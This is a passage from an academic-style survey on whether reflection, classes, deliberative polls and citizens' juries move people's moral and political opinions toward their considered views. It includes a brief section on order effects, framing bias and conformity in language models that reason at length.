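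Later work suggests that the harm depends on the task. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that giving reasons worsened judgements on an intuitive task but improved them on an analytical one. The bolder claim that people make complicated choices better after distraction than after conscious thought has held up poorly in experiments. Several published in 2009 found no benefit from distraction, and in one of them people chose better when they had a memory aid while thinking.

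Judging whether sixteen-year-olds should vote involves both sorts of task. Asking assembly members to justify their views might help them use the evidence on turnout, but it might also lead them to give too much weight to whatever is easiest to put into words.

### A class on eating meat

Reading and discussion can change people's moral views where a minute of private thought does not. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, divided 1,332 students in four philosophy courses into two groups. One read a ten-page article against eating meat, could watch an eleven-minute video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes. The other did the same for the ethics of giving to charity. Cokelet and Singer expected the class on meat to change what students ate. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because philosophy professors are much more likely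 than other professors to condemn eating meat but say they eat about as much of it.

Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also had campus receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Among students who used free restaurant vouchers, about 90% in both groups bought meat.

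It isn't clear that the argument itself persuaded them. The teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were all vegetarians, and agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% among one assistant's students to 59% among another's. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) therefore used assistants with different diets and showed a film of factory farms to only half the classes. Agreement rose from 37% to 54%, with no difference between students who had seen the film and those who had not. Among 113 students with receipts, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 42%, while it stayed constant among 226 students who had not taken the class. The share may have fallen more among students who saw the film.

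The charity group's answers are some evidence that the content of the articles mattered, and that not every one-sided article followed by an hour's discussion would have pulled students towards its conclusion. That group read an article arguing that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries that could save a life, but afterwards they were slightly less inclined than the meat group to say they would avoid such spending. This doesn't show that the students who changed their minds moved closer to their A*s. The researchers chose the topic of meat-eating partly because most philosophers who write about it think people should eat less factory-farmed meat, but those philosophers' views are a reasonable guide only if they have reflected well.

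The change may also not last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Andrew Jalil and colleagues, in which 215 economics students attended a session either on the climate and health effects of meat or on inequality. Among students who attended the session on meat, the share of meals containing meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then gradually returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year. The students may have stopped believing the argument, or they may have still believed it but gone back to their habits. Meal receipts alone aren't enough to tell which happened, and only the first explanation would count against the view the students held just after the session.

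### Two minutes in groups of three

*Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan et al., 2019) describes an experiment in which two live audiences, of 3,288 and 582 people, discussed four controversial cases, including an abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy. Each person first rated how acceptable the action in each case was, from 0 to 10, and how confident they were. They then formed groups of three and had up to two minutes per case to agree on a rating or record that they couldn't. Afterward, each person rated the actions again in private.

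Groups were more likely to agree when the people at the two extremes were unsure and the person in the middle was confident. Navajas and colleagues call these confident people in the middle "confident grays". The person in the middle also had more influence on the group's rating than simple or confidence-weighted averaging would predict. In groups that agreed, each extreme member's later private rating moved towards the other's original view, by about a third of a point for each point of difference in that view. There was no such effect in groups that failed to agree.

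The average view within a group became more extreme in 41.1% of discussions and less extreme in 42.5%, so discussion didn't consistently make people more moderate. The moderating shifts were larger, averaging 1.49 points against 1.11, but the net movement towards the middle of the scale was only about 0.2 points. A group can become more extreme by moving towards its median member. For example, if three people begin at 0, 9 and 10, their average is 6.3, and it rises to 9 if they all adopt the median view.

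The researchers didn't assign confidence at random, so confident moderates may have differed in other ways that helped their groups agree. The experiment also can't show whether they deserved their influence. A moderate may be confident because she has thought hard about both sides, or because she thinks the truth always lies in between. Either kind of confidence would help a group agree, but only the first gives its members a reason to trust the result.

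### Language models that reason at length

Researchers can have a language model read Push first and then, in a new run with no memory of the earlier one, read Switch first. A philosopher who has read Push can't start over in this way. Researchers can also make the model reason for much longer by allowing it to write more before it answers.

Longer reasoning sometimes makes models less accurate even when a question has a right answer. Aryo Gema and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with tasks they designed to cause mistakes. In one, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant probabilities, and has to say how many fruits there are. Anthropic's Claude models became more distracted by the irrelevant details as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o-series models ignored the distractions but relied too heavily on how the problem was framed. When predicting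 students' grades, models that reasoned for longer tended to abandon sensible assumptions for misleading correlations. These tasks show that longer reasoning can do harm, but they don't measure how often it does, and longer reasoning helps on many mathematical problems.

The wording of a moral question can affect models' answers more than people's. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so their advice could reverse when the question was phrased the opposite way. People did not show this bias. Step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably correct a model's poor initial view, since the models that He and colleagues tested became more entrenched in their initial leanings, especially on contested opinions.

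Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the models answered at the same time and then saw one another's verdicts, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3.1% of cases, while the other two changed theirs in 28% to 41%. When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 and Gemini conformed much more than Claude, and their verdicts depended strongly on the speaking order. GPT-4.1's firmness in the first format therefore did not show that its views were settled.

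These models date from late 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. A more direct test of reflection would vary both the length of reasoning and the order of the cases. Suppose that after a few hundred words of reasoning, a model rates Switch at 3.2 when it comes first and 4.2 when it comes second. If the ratings are 3.6 and 3.8 after 20,000 words, longer reasoning has removed most of the order effect. If they are still 3.2 and 4.2 but vary less from run to run, the model's answers have become more consistent but still depend on the order as much as before. Even the first result would not be evidence about a particular person's A* unless the model's reflection resembled that person's.

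### Years of reflection

Participants in these experiments thought about a question for between a minute and a few hours, while professional ethicists have often thought about such questions for decades. In a survey described in Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?*, almost 60% of ethicists considered eating meat wrong, compared with just under 45% of other philosophers and 19.6% of professors in other fields. The three groups differed much less in what they ate.

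If reflection caused this difference of opinion, that would be evidence that many other people would condemn eating meat if they thought about it long enough. But people who already worry about animals may be more likely to become ethicists, and ethicists influence one another. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations.

Some evidence also suggests that long reflection doesn't erase differences that people bring to it. Extraverts and introverts tend to have different intuitions about free will. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011), Schulz, Cokely and Feltz found that personality still predicted the judgements of people with proven expertise on the subject. These experts might converge with far more time, but their training had not brought them to a common view independent of temperament.

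To find out where years of reflection lead, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to study a question for years and compare them with people who did not. Even much shorter follow-ups are hard to do. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had hoped to measure whether their class still affected students a year or more later, but the COVID-19 pandemic prevented them from collecting the data.

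## Deliberative polls with control groups

A deliberative poll gives people a day or more to think about public questions, far longer than most experiments on moral judgement allow. The organizers often also survey a control group who stay at home, so that they can separate the effect of the event from whatever else changed people's minds in the meantime.

### How a deliberative poll works

America in One Room brought registered voters from across the United States to a hotel in Dallas in September 2019. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the procedure:

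1. The research organization NORC recruited a stratified random sample, which draws people from different sections of the electorate. They rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).
2. The participants received a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee of people with different views had checked its balance and accuracy.
3. The organizers divided the participants at random into groups of about 13, which stayed together all weekend. Each had a moderator trained to give no hint of their own opinions.
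4. Group discussions on the economy, immigration, health care, the environment and foreign policy alternated with sessions in which opposing experts answered the groups' questions. Each session lasted 90 minutes. The groups could also send questions to neutral fact checkers.
5. Just before leaving, 523 participants rated the proposals again in confidence.
6. A control group of 844 voters from the same national panel answered the questionnaire at about the same times, without the briefing or the discussions.

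The groups never voted, because Fishkin and colleagues wanted to limit the pressure to conform. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

To estimate the effect of the event, researchers subtract the change among the controls from the change among the participants. Suppose that average support for a carbon tax rises from 4.0 to 5.5 among participants, and from 4.0 to 4.3 among controls because of a heatwave. The estimated effect of the weekend is then 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2. This comparison removes the influence of news that reaches both groups, but it doesn't show which part of the weekend changed people's minds. People willing to spend a weekend in Dallas may also differ from people who only fill in questionnaires. In America in One Room, however, the two groups started with similar opinions of people who strongly disagreed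 with them, and similar scores on five of seven general political knowledge questions.

### What changed over the weekend

Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans gave the most extreme answers, at opposite ends of the scale, and most of the other party members with an opinion leaned the same way as their own party's extremes. The average ratings of the two parties moved like this on five of them:

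| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08 → 7.94 | 3.49 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

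Compared with the controls, the parties moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals. That count includes rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, where the gap did not shrink significantly but the average Republican rating went from opposition to support.

Both parties moved against cutting refugee numbers, which Democrats already opposed, and against a higher minimum wage, which Republicans already opposed. Participants were therefore not just splitting the difference out of politeness. They also gave substantive reasons for some changes. Democrats worried about the cost of the economic proposals and about a national minimum wage that ignored local differences.

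Among party members who began at 0 or 10, the two sides moved closer on all 26 proposals. The movement was significantly larger than among controls who began at the same extremes. Without that comparison the result would be weak evidence, because someone at the end of a scale can only move inwards.

Democrats and Republicans moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that did not sharply divide the parties. This fits the researchers' explanation that partisans had formed their opinions on the most divisive issues after hearing mostly one side. There may also have been less of a gap to close on these 21 proposals.

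### Ten months later

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) averaged each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Over the weekend, participants moved to the right on economic questions but to the left on the other four topics and overall. By July 2020, they had moved much of the way back. Their views still differed somewhat from where they had started, but after allowing for changes among the controls, the researchers found no lasting effect of the weekend on policy views.

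Participants remained more politically engaged than the controls. They followed the presidential campaign more closely and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. They were more likely to know which party controlled each chamber of Congress. Their scores on that question had not risen by the end of the weekend, so they had probably learned the answer afterwards.

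The difference in voting was much larger. In October 2020, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, while controls preferred him by 3.8. The makeup of the two groups changed little between surveys, so uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the gap. Fishkin and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the controls and used it to predict participants' votes. The model worked well for most people but underestimated support for Biden among those who had started slightly left of centre.

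Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening" that made participants more engaged and more likely to vote in line with their policy views. But their estimates account for only part of the difference. If it came from participants switching from Trump to Biden, about 12 in every 100 would have had to switch to widen the margin by 24 points. The researchers estimate that the opinion changes made over the weekend raised the probability of voting for Biden by about 2 points overall, and by about 6 points among those who started slightly left of centre. Even these estimates depend on the assumption that no unmeasured trait affected both how people responded to the weekend and how they voted.

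### Whether a considered view was reached and then lost

Fishkin and colleagues do not think the reversion undermines the poll as a way of consulting the public. The poll is meant to find out what people think while the issues are fresh and they have engaged with the competing arguments. The researchers expect opinions to drift back afterwards, as memories fade and people return to their usual friends and news sources.

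Similarly, jurors are better placed to reach a verdict at the end of a trial than a year later, when they have forgotten most of the evidence. If the Dallas weekend worked like a trial, people's Sunday answers could be closer to their full-consideration attitudes (A*) than the answers they gave in July.

But people also sign timeshare contracts after a weekend of presentations and regret it when they get home. The Dallas participants spent three days with the same dozen strangers, the same briefing and the same experts. If their new views depended on that group and that selection of arguments, their July answers could be closer to A* than the ones they gave in Dallas. But a view formed under the pressures of an election campaign isn't especially likely to be someone's considered view either, so both sets of answers could be far from A*.

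The drift back would be expected in either case, so it can't show which happened. Organizers could learn more by waiting ten months and then sending a random half of the participants a reminder of the arguments on both sides to read at home. Suppose average support for a proposal had risen from 4 to 6 over the weekend and then fallen to 4.2. If support among people who received the reminder returned to about 6, forgetting would be the more likely explanation. If it stayed near 4.2 even though they could now recall the arguments, the weekend's company or atmosphere probably contributed a lot to the original change.

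How much the reversion matters depends on the purpose of the poll. If a government wants advice from a fairly chosen group that has heard both sides, it can take the advice when the weekend ends, and participants don't need to remember their reasons months later. If the weekend is meant to start a longer process of reflection, the reversion is a serious problem, because participants would have to begin a second weekend by relearning much of what they learned in the first.

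### Later polls with follow-ups

Most of the same researchers ran a larger poll on climate and energy in 2021, described in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025). The poll had 661 controls and 962 participants, who met online in 104 groups. An automated moderator limited each contribution to 45 seconds, prompted quiet members to speak and intervened when people were uncivil. Participants' average answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, nearly always in favour of doing more about climate change. On many issues, Republican support for climate action rose from around 35% to at least 55%. Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear power plants.

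A year later, participants who considered climate change important were more likely than other participants to want Democrats to control Congress. The researchers found no such link in the control group. Participants who still considered climate change unimportant were less likely to want a Democratic Congress than similar people in the control group. Deliberation therefore seems to have strengthened the connection between people's priorities and their votes, rather than simply making everyone more favourable to one party. This connection can outlast opinions on particular policies.

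In July 2024, another poll brought together more than 400 young voters. Siu reports in *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* that some opinion changes persisted in surveys before and after that year's presidential election. For example, participants were more committed to bipartisan policies on energy independence and still preferred education to regulation for dealing with young people's use of social media. Reversion is therefore not inevitable, but these follow-ups came only a few months after the event. First-time voters may also have had fewer settled opinions to return to.

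### Discussion among people who already agree

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2000) has argued that discussion often makes a group more extreme in the direction it already leaned. He calls this *group polarization*, which is different from the usual meaning of polarization, where two parties grow further apart.

One cause is an unbalanced supply of arguments. Suppose six people lean towards a carbon tax. Each knows two arguments for it that the others haven't heard, and they all know the same argument against it. After they share everything, each knows twelve arguments for the tax and still only one against. They could all become more confident without anyone reasoning badly or giving in to pressure. Another cause is that people compare themselves with the group and adjust their opinions to fit in.

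For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 people from two Colorado cities, Boulder and Colorado Springs, discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, in separate groups for each city. Boulder is mostly liberal and Colorado Springs mostly conservative. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, so the gap between the cities grew, while differences of opinion within the groups shrank. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade et al., 2010) reports that even the opinions people gave anonymously became more extreme and more alike.

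This does not prove that discussion moved anyone further from their A*, since people in Boulder and Colorado Springs might disagree even more after unlimited reflection. But a group that hears mostly one side would have difficulty finding out what its members would think after such reflection.

Sunstein and Fishkin disagree less about deliberative polls than their results might suggest. Sunstein conceded in 2000 that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize, and attributed this to their unusual setting, in which organizers present materials on each issue. The Colorado experiment is therefore better evidence about conversations among like-minded people than about a poll with mixed groups and a balanced briefing.

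### Evidence from 21 polls

The political scientists who defined A* later checked how often discussion had these effects in 21 deliberative polls. Their data cover 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Each group discussed several issues, which gives 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. On a scale from 0 to 1, they measured three kinds of change:

- *Homogenization* is the fall in the standard deviation of the group's opinions, a measure of how spread out they are.
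- *Polarization* is the movement of the group's average away from 0.5, in the direction it already leaned. If a group starts at 0.6 and ends at 0.65, the value is 0.05. If it starts at 0.4 and ends at 0.45, the value is −0.05.
- *Domination* is the movement of the group's average towards the initial views of its more advantaged members, such as men or people with more education or income.

They found little of any of them:

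| Change | Share of cases in which it occurred | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination, by measure of advantage | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

These averages are tiny. In a group of twenty with a wide range of opinions, two people at opposite ends could produce a homogenization of 0.015 by each moving 0.1 towards the middle. The average participant's answer moved by about 0.2 on an issue, in one direction or the other, so a reluctance to change opinions doesn't explain the small averages.

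The political scientists infer that most of the change came from weighing the merits of the arguments. Social pressure would regularly make groups more uniform, more extreme and more deferential to advantaged members. Weighing the merits should move people towards their A*s, which would make some groups more extreme and others more moderate. One-sided news and like-minded friends may have left some people with views more extreme than their A*s, while inattention may have left others with views that were too moderate. If these influences are about equally strong, careful deliberation should produce polarization about half the time.

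This argument depends on an assumption about A*. If ordinary life mostly leaves people's opinions more moderate than their A*s, careful weighing should have polarized most groups, and a rate of 45.4% would be evidence against the quality of the deliberation. The results can't show which assumption is right, because nobody observes A* to compare it with people's opinions.

A biased poll could also pass all three tests. Suppose a slanted briefing raises everyone's opinion by 0.1. On half the issues the groups start at 0.6 and rise to 0.7, so they polarize. On the other half they start at 0.4 and rise to 0.5, so they become more moderate. Average polarization is then zero, and so is homogenization, because everyone moves by the same amount. Domination also averages zero if the advantaged members start above their group's average as often as below it. The analysis of 21 polls is good evidence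 against strong and regular pressure within small groups, but it can't detect a bias that every group shares.

### The effect of where people sit

Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, found that people's views depend on who they deliberate with. They studied town hall meetings about the American budget deficit that AmericaSpeaks held in 19 cities on one day in June 2010. Participants drew shuffled cards that told them where to sit, usually with about nine other people. The researchers analysed surveys from 2,793 people at 339 tables, who gave their opinions before and after the discussion on six ways of reducing the deficit.

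People at more conservative tables tended to become more conservative, and people at more liberal tables more liberal. But Esterling and colleagues did not find the pattern Sunstein's theory predicts, in which conservatives become especially conservative when surrounded by other conservatives, and likewise for liberals. They also found no such pattern in data from a similar 2007 event on health care in California.

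People at the same table also tended to change their minds together on specific policies, in ways that their general ideology did not explain. Those who rated the discussion as more informative were more likely to accept policies associated with the other side, with liberals moving towards cutting spending programmes and conservatives towards taxing the rich. Esterling and colleagues take this as a sign that people were responding to reasons. They also doubt that the changes were mere conformity, because people answered the final survey in private.

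Privacy makes it less likely that people were pretending to agree, but they may still have been sincerely persuaded by whoever happened to sit next to them. That is a problem for estimating A*. When conservative and liberal tables pulled similar people in opposite directions, at least some of those people must have ended up away from their A*s, as with the random order of the boxcar cases.

The poll's overall result may be more reliable than any individual's answer. Suppose sitting at a conservative table moves a person 0.03 to the right and a liberal table moves them 0.03 to the left. If equal numbers of people sit at each kind of table, the overall average doesn't change, although two people with the same A* could leave 0.06 apart. The effects would not cancel if one side's arguments were more persuasive in conversation for reasons unrelated to their merits.

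### Information without discussion

Learning new facts doesn't seem to be the only reason people change their minds in deliberative polls. Experiments that separate information from discussion suggest that just mailing participants a briefing wouldn't have the same effect.

*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment within a deliberative poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut. The 133 participants discussed expanding a local airport and sharing revenue between towns. Half discussed the airport first, and the other half started with revenue sharing. Partway through, everyone had received the invitation and the briefing, but only half had formally discussed each issue, so comparing the halves isolates the effect of the formal sessions.

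According to the research network J-PAL's summary, *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, those sessions caused most of the change in opinions on revenue sharing. They had a smaller effect on opinions about the airport, probably because people had already heard and talked a lot about it. But the sessions may have supplied new information, so this experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of talking from the effect of learning.

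A larger experiment in Tanzania comes closer. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,000 adults about what the country should do with newly discovered natural gas. They randomly chose some people to watch a documentary about the issue, and others to watch it and then deliberate for two days. The Center for Global Development, which ran the project with Fishkin's team, says 400 people deliberated.

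Both groups learned about the same amount, as measured by a test on gas policy. But those who only watched the documentary showed no detectable change of opinion on any topic. Those who also deliberated became more supportive of selling gas abroad instead of subsidizing fuel at home, and of independent oversight of the revenue. Their support for paying some of the revenue directly to households fell sharply.

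Talking may have helped participants work out what the facts meant for their own lives. But they had also questioned experts, and on direct payments they moved closer to the opinion of Tanzania's policy elites. They may have heard good reasons that weren't in the documentary, or they may have deferred to people who seemed to know more. The deliberation included both expert panels and small groups, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

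Sandefur and colleagues found no sign that people moved towards the initial majority in their group, the views of its men, or the opinions of its facilitator. This seems to conflict with the effect of table composition in the American budget meetings. But 400 people in groups of 15 make only about 27 groups, compared with 339 American tables, so an effect of the same size would have been harder to detect.

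Thinking alone may provide some of the benefits of discussion. For *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) recruited several hundred constituents of two US senators to consider immigration reform. Some joined an online discussion, while others worked alone through a questionnaire that required them to watch the same videos and confront the same trade-offs. A control group had access to the material but could skip it.

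Deliberating alone had clear benefits over having access to the information, and the overall effect of group discussion was almost twice as large. Minozzi and colleagues also found little evidence that people who dislike conflict, or who have less education, benefited less from talking than from thinking alone. But the benefits they measured included knowledge, emotions, satisfaction with the experience, and self-reported changes of mind, and someone could do well on all of these while moving away from their A*.

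### What more time might add

None of these experiments randomly varied how long people deliberated, so they can't show whether a second weekend would bring people closer to their A*s. But the documentary alone did little to change opinions in Tanzania, which suggests that extra reading time is a poor substitute for extra discussion.

The New Haven results also suggest diminishing returns. If people change their minds less about an airport they have already argued over for years, they may also change their minds less in a second weekend of deliberation than in the first. When most of a change fades within ten months, several short meetings spread over a year might have more effect than one long event.

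Longer deliberation could also strengthen group members' influence on one another. Participants in America in One Room stayed in the same group throughout, which helped them get to know one another but also prolonged that influence. To separate the effect of time from the effect of the group, organizers could randomly assign people to one weekend or three, and have half of the three-weekend participants change groups each weekend. Suppose people from the same initial group average 0.6 after the first weekend. If those who stay together reach 0.8 after two more weekends while those who change groups return to 0.5, the extra movement to 0.8 probably came from staying with the same people.

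## Citizens' juries and assemblies measured stage by stage

A citizens' jury is a smaller version of a citizens' assembly, with about 12 to 25 members rather than the hundred or so an assembly often has. A jury may take only two days, but an assembly can last most of a year, far longer than a deliberative poll.

Unlike polls, citizens' juries and assemblies end in a joint recommendation, which researchers can compare with the members' private opinions. The two can differ, because a divided group can agree on a vague sentence and a nearly unanimous one can weaken its conclusions. If researchers question members at several points, they can also see when opinions change.

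### One question in three Scottish towns

Organizers rarely run the same jury more than once. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, analyse an exception. In 2013 and 2014, 47 people on three Scottish juries considered what principles should guide decisions about onshore windfarms. Coldstream had no windfarm nearby, Helensburgh had a proposal for a small one 2 km away, and Aberfeldy had a large one within 10 km. The procedure was the same in each town:

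1. On the first Saturday, jurors heard an impartial overview of energy and climate change. They then heard one witness for and one against wind power, and another pair on windfarms. In each session they agreed on questions in small groups and put them to the witnesses.
2. During a break of two or three weeks, they could read a handbook and the witnesses' written answers to leftover questions.
3. On the second Saturday, without the witnesses, they wrote principles, voted on each one and ranked them.

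Jurors filled in a questionnaire at the start and end of both days. Six of the statements in it made up a scale of support for wind power, from −12 (most negative) to 12 (most positive). The average scores were:

| Jury | Start | After the witnesses | After the break | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Helensburgh | 0.4 | −6.6 | −6.4 | −8.2 |
| Aberfeldy | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

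Across all 47 jurors, the average fell from 2.6 to −1.3, and about four-fifths of the fall came on the first day. Thompson and colleagues conclude that information moved opinion more than the later discussion did. Helensburgh accounts for much of this pattern. In Aberfeldy, support fell as much during the break as on the first day, and both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

The procedure did not bring the towns' views closer together. The gap between Helensburgh and Aberfeldy grew from 3.9 points to 10.5, while the gap between Coldstream and Aberfeldy stayed at about 1.5. People who live near different windfarms may have good reasons to disagree about local windfarms, but these statements were mainly about Scotland's energy policy. If the Helensburgh and Aberfeldy jurors had the same average A*, at least one jury finished more than 5 points away from it.

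Thompson and colleagues attribute much of the difference to who attended. Most of the recruits who did not turn up in Helensburgh had expressed moderate support for wind energy when recruited. That left a jury of ten men and four women, only one of whom was consistently positive about wind power. Roberts and Escobar (2015) report in *Involving communities in deliberation* that this jury scrutinized the evidence unevenly and that its members raised few counter-arguments as a consensus against windfarms emerged. The jury resembled the like-minded groups in Colorado that became more extreme after discussion.

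But Helensburgh also differed in other ways. It was the only town with a live proposal, although half the jurors hadn't heard of it. A nearby nuclear submarine base was a major employer, and several jurors favoured nuclear power. With only one jury in each town, the effects of composition and location can't be separated. A second Helensburgh jury with more supporters of wind power would have helped to separate them.

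### What the juries recommended

The three juries wrote 42 principles between them. Roberts and Escobar sorted these into nine themes, six of which appeared in all three juries, and found striking similarities. The juries agreed less about what should actually happen:

| Issue | Coldstream | Helensburgh | Aberfeldy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfarms | Limit their density (9 to 5) | Build none (10 to 1) | Limit turbines in each region (unanimous) |
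| Energy sources | Use all, including fossil fuels (10 to 4) | Compare the alternatives (unanimous) | Phase out traditional sources (15 to 2) |
| Local people | Involve them in decisions (unanimous) | No principle | Listen to them (unanimous) and let them vote (14 to 3) |
| Energy use | Reduce it (14 to 0) | Reduce it at home (11 to 3) | Reduce it (15 to 0) |

The votes leave out jurors who were unsure. A theme such as "energy mix" is broad enough to include both using fossil fuels and phasing them out, so shared themes are weak evidence that the juries reached the same conclusion. Even where they supported the same policy, they gave it different priority. Reducing energy use ranked first in Coldstream, joint eighth in Helensburgh and twelfth in Aberfeldy.

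Some of the votes changed within a single day. The Coldstream jury voted 10 to 5 to use only renewable energy sources, then voted 10 to 4 to use all energy sources. With 15 jurors, at least five must have voted for both. Roberts and Escobar think the discussion changed some people's minds, but they also report that the jurors were exhausted and confused about the voting.

The Helensburgh recommendations looked milder than the jurors' opinions. The jurors' average support for wind power was −8.2 on a scale whose lowest point is −12, but the jury ranked its principle against all windfarms joint last. In its top principles, it asked for independent impact assessments and cost-benefit analysis. A minister who read only those would not have guessed how strongly the jurors opposed wind power.

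Roberts and Escobar calculate that each jury had only eight hours to discuss the evidence and agree on its principles, and they believe a third day would have made a considerable difference. However, more discussion alone might not have corrected factual mistakes. Jurors learned about climate change and energy on the first day and during the break, but not on the second day, when some of them passed on incorrect information.

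### Changing one's mind before the discussion

An earlier Australian jury showed a similar pattern. In 2000, twelve people spent four days considering the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through protected rainforest in Far North Queensland. Their options ranged from closing the road to paving it with bitumen. Goodin and Niemeyer found in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* that the jurors' attitudes changed more while they were receiving information than during the formal discussion.

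The discussion may still be necessary despite this. Goodin and Niemeyer argue that much deliberation happens inside people's heads. A juror listening to a witness can imagine how someone else would reply. She also knows that she will soon have to defend her opinion to the others, which gives her a reason to listen carefully. If she expected only to fill in a questionnaire, the same witness might affect her less.

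The information phase in Queensland came first and lasted three times as long as the discussion, so jurors had more time and more room to change their minds during it. In Scotland the two phases were equally long, but information still came first. Thompson and colleagues cite Canadian assemblies that held discussions before and after the information session, and there too the information had the most influence. They also cite a 2011 Irish mini-public whose members changed their opinions more than a control group that received only the information packs. Together these results suggest that information has the most effect on people who are going to discuss it. This is consistent with the result in Tanzania, where a documentary alone changed few opinions.

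The phases also overlap. Scottish jurors talked to one another on the first day, over lunch and while choosing questions, and they exchanged information on the second day. The timing of a change therefore doesn't identify its cause. It doesn't show whether the change was an improvement either, because a persuasive but misleading witness would also have the most effect on the first day.

### An index of reasons and preferences

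Researchers have tried to measure the quality of a group's reasoning without first deciding which conclusion is right. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, propose the *Deliberative Reason Index*. The idea behind it is that two people who agree about the relevant considerations should agree to about the same degree on what to do. The researchers calculate it like this:

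1. Each participant sorts 20 to 40 statements about the issue, covering both facts and values, from "most agree" to "most disagree".
2. Each participant ranks a short list of policies, usually fewer than ten.
3. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate how closely the two sets of answers to the statements correlate, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). They do the same for the policy rankings.
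4. They plot each pair as a point, with agreement on considerations on one axis and agreement on policies on the other. A pair is consistent if its point lies close to the diagonal, where the two correlations are equal.
5. They combine the distances from the diagonal into a score for each person and then for the group. A higher score means greater consistency, and random answers give a score near 0.

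In a small example, three people rank four statements by how much they agree with them, and also rank four possible voting ages (16, 17, 18 and 21). Ana and Ben both agree most that sixteen-year-olds are mature enough to vote and that voting early forms a habit. They differ only in the order of the last two statements, so their correlation is 0.8. Cleo ranks the statements in the opposite order from Ana. Ana ranks the ages from lowest to highest, and Cleo from highest to lowest. Ben first ranks them 18, 21, 17, 16 because that is roughly his party's position. After a discussion, he notices that this ranking doesn't fit his beliefs about young people and changes it to 17, 16, 18, 21.

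| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on ages, before | Difference, before | Agreement on ages, after | Difference, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Ana and Cleo | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Ben and Cleo | −0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 0 |

A pair's distance from the diagonal is its difference divided by √2, so the average distance falls from 0.75 to 0. The group is now perfectly consistent even though Ana and Cleo still disagree about everything, so the index does not measure consensus.

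### Where the index rose and where it didn't

Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index for 19 forums, most of them mini-publics. It rose in 16 and fell in three. The Queensland jury had the largest rise, from −0.07 to 0.49. The researchers think that misleading claims by both environmentalists and developers had divided people who shared many concerns, and that the jury helped them see this.

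Two of the studies had control groups. In Uppsala, Sweden, the index rose from 0.34 to 0.53 in one deliberating group and from 0.43 to 0.67 in another, but fell from 0.40 to 0.28 among people who only answered the survey. In an Australian jury on genome editing, it rose from 0.34 to 0.47, compared with a rise from 0.43 to 0.45 in the control group. So answering the questions twice probably doesn't explain the rises in the deliberating groups.

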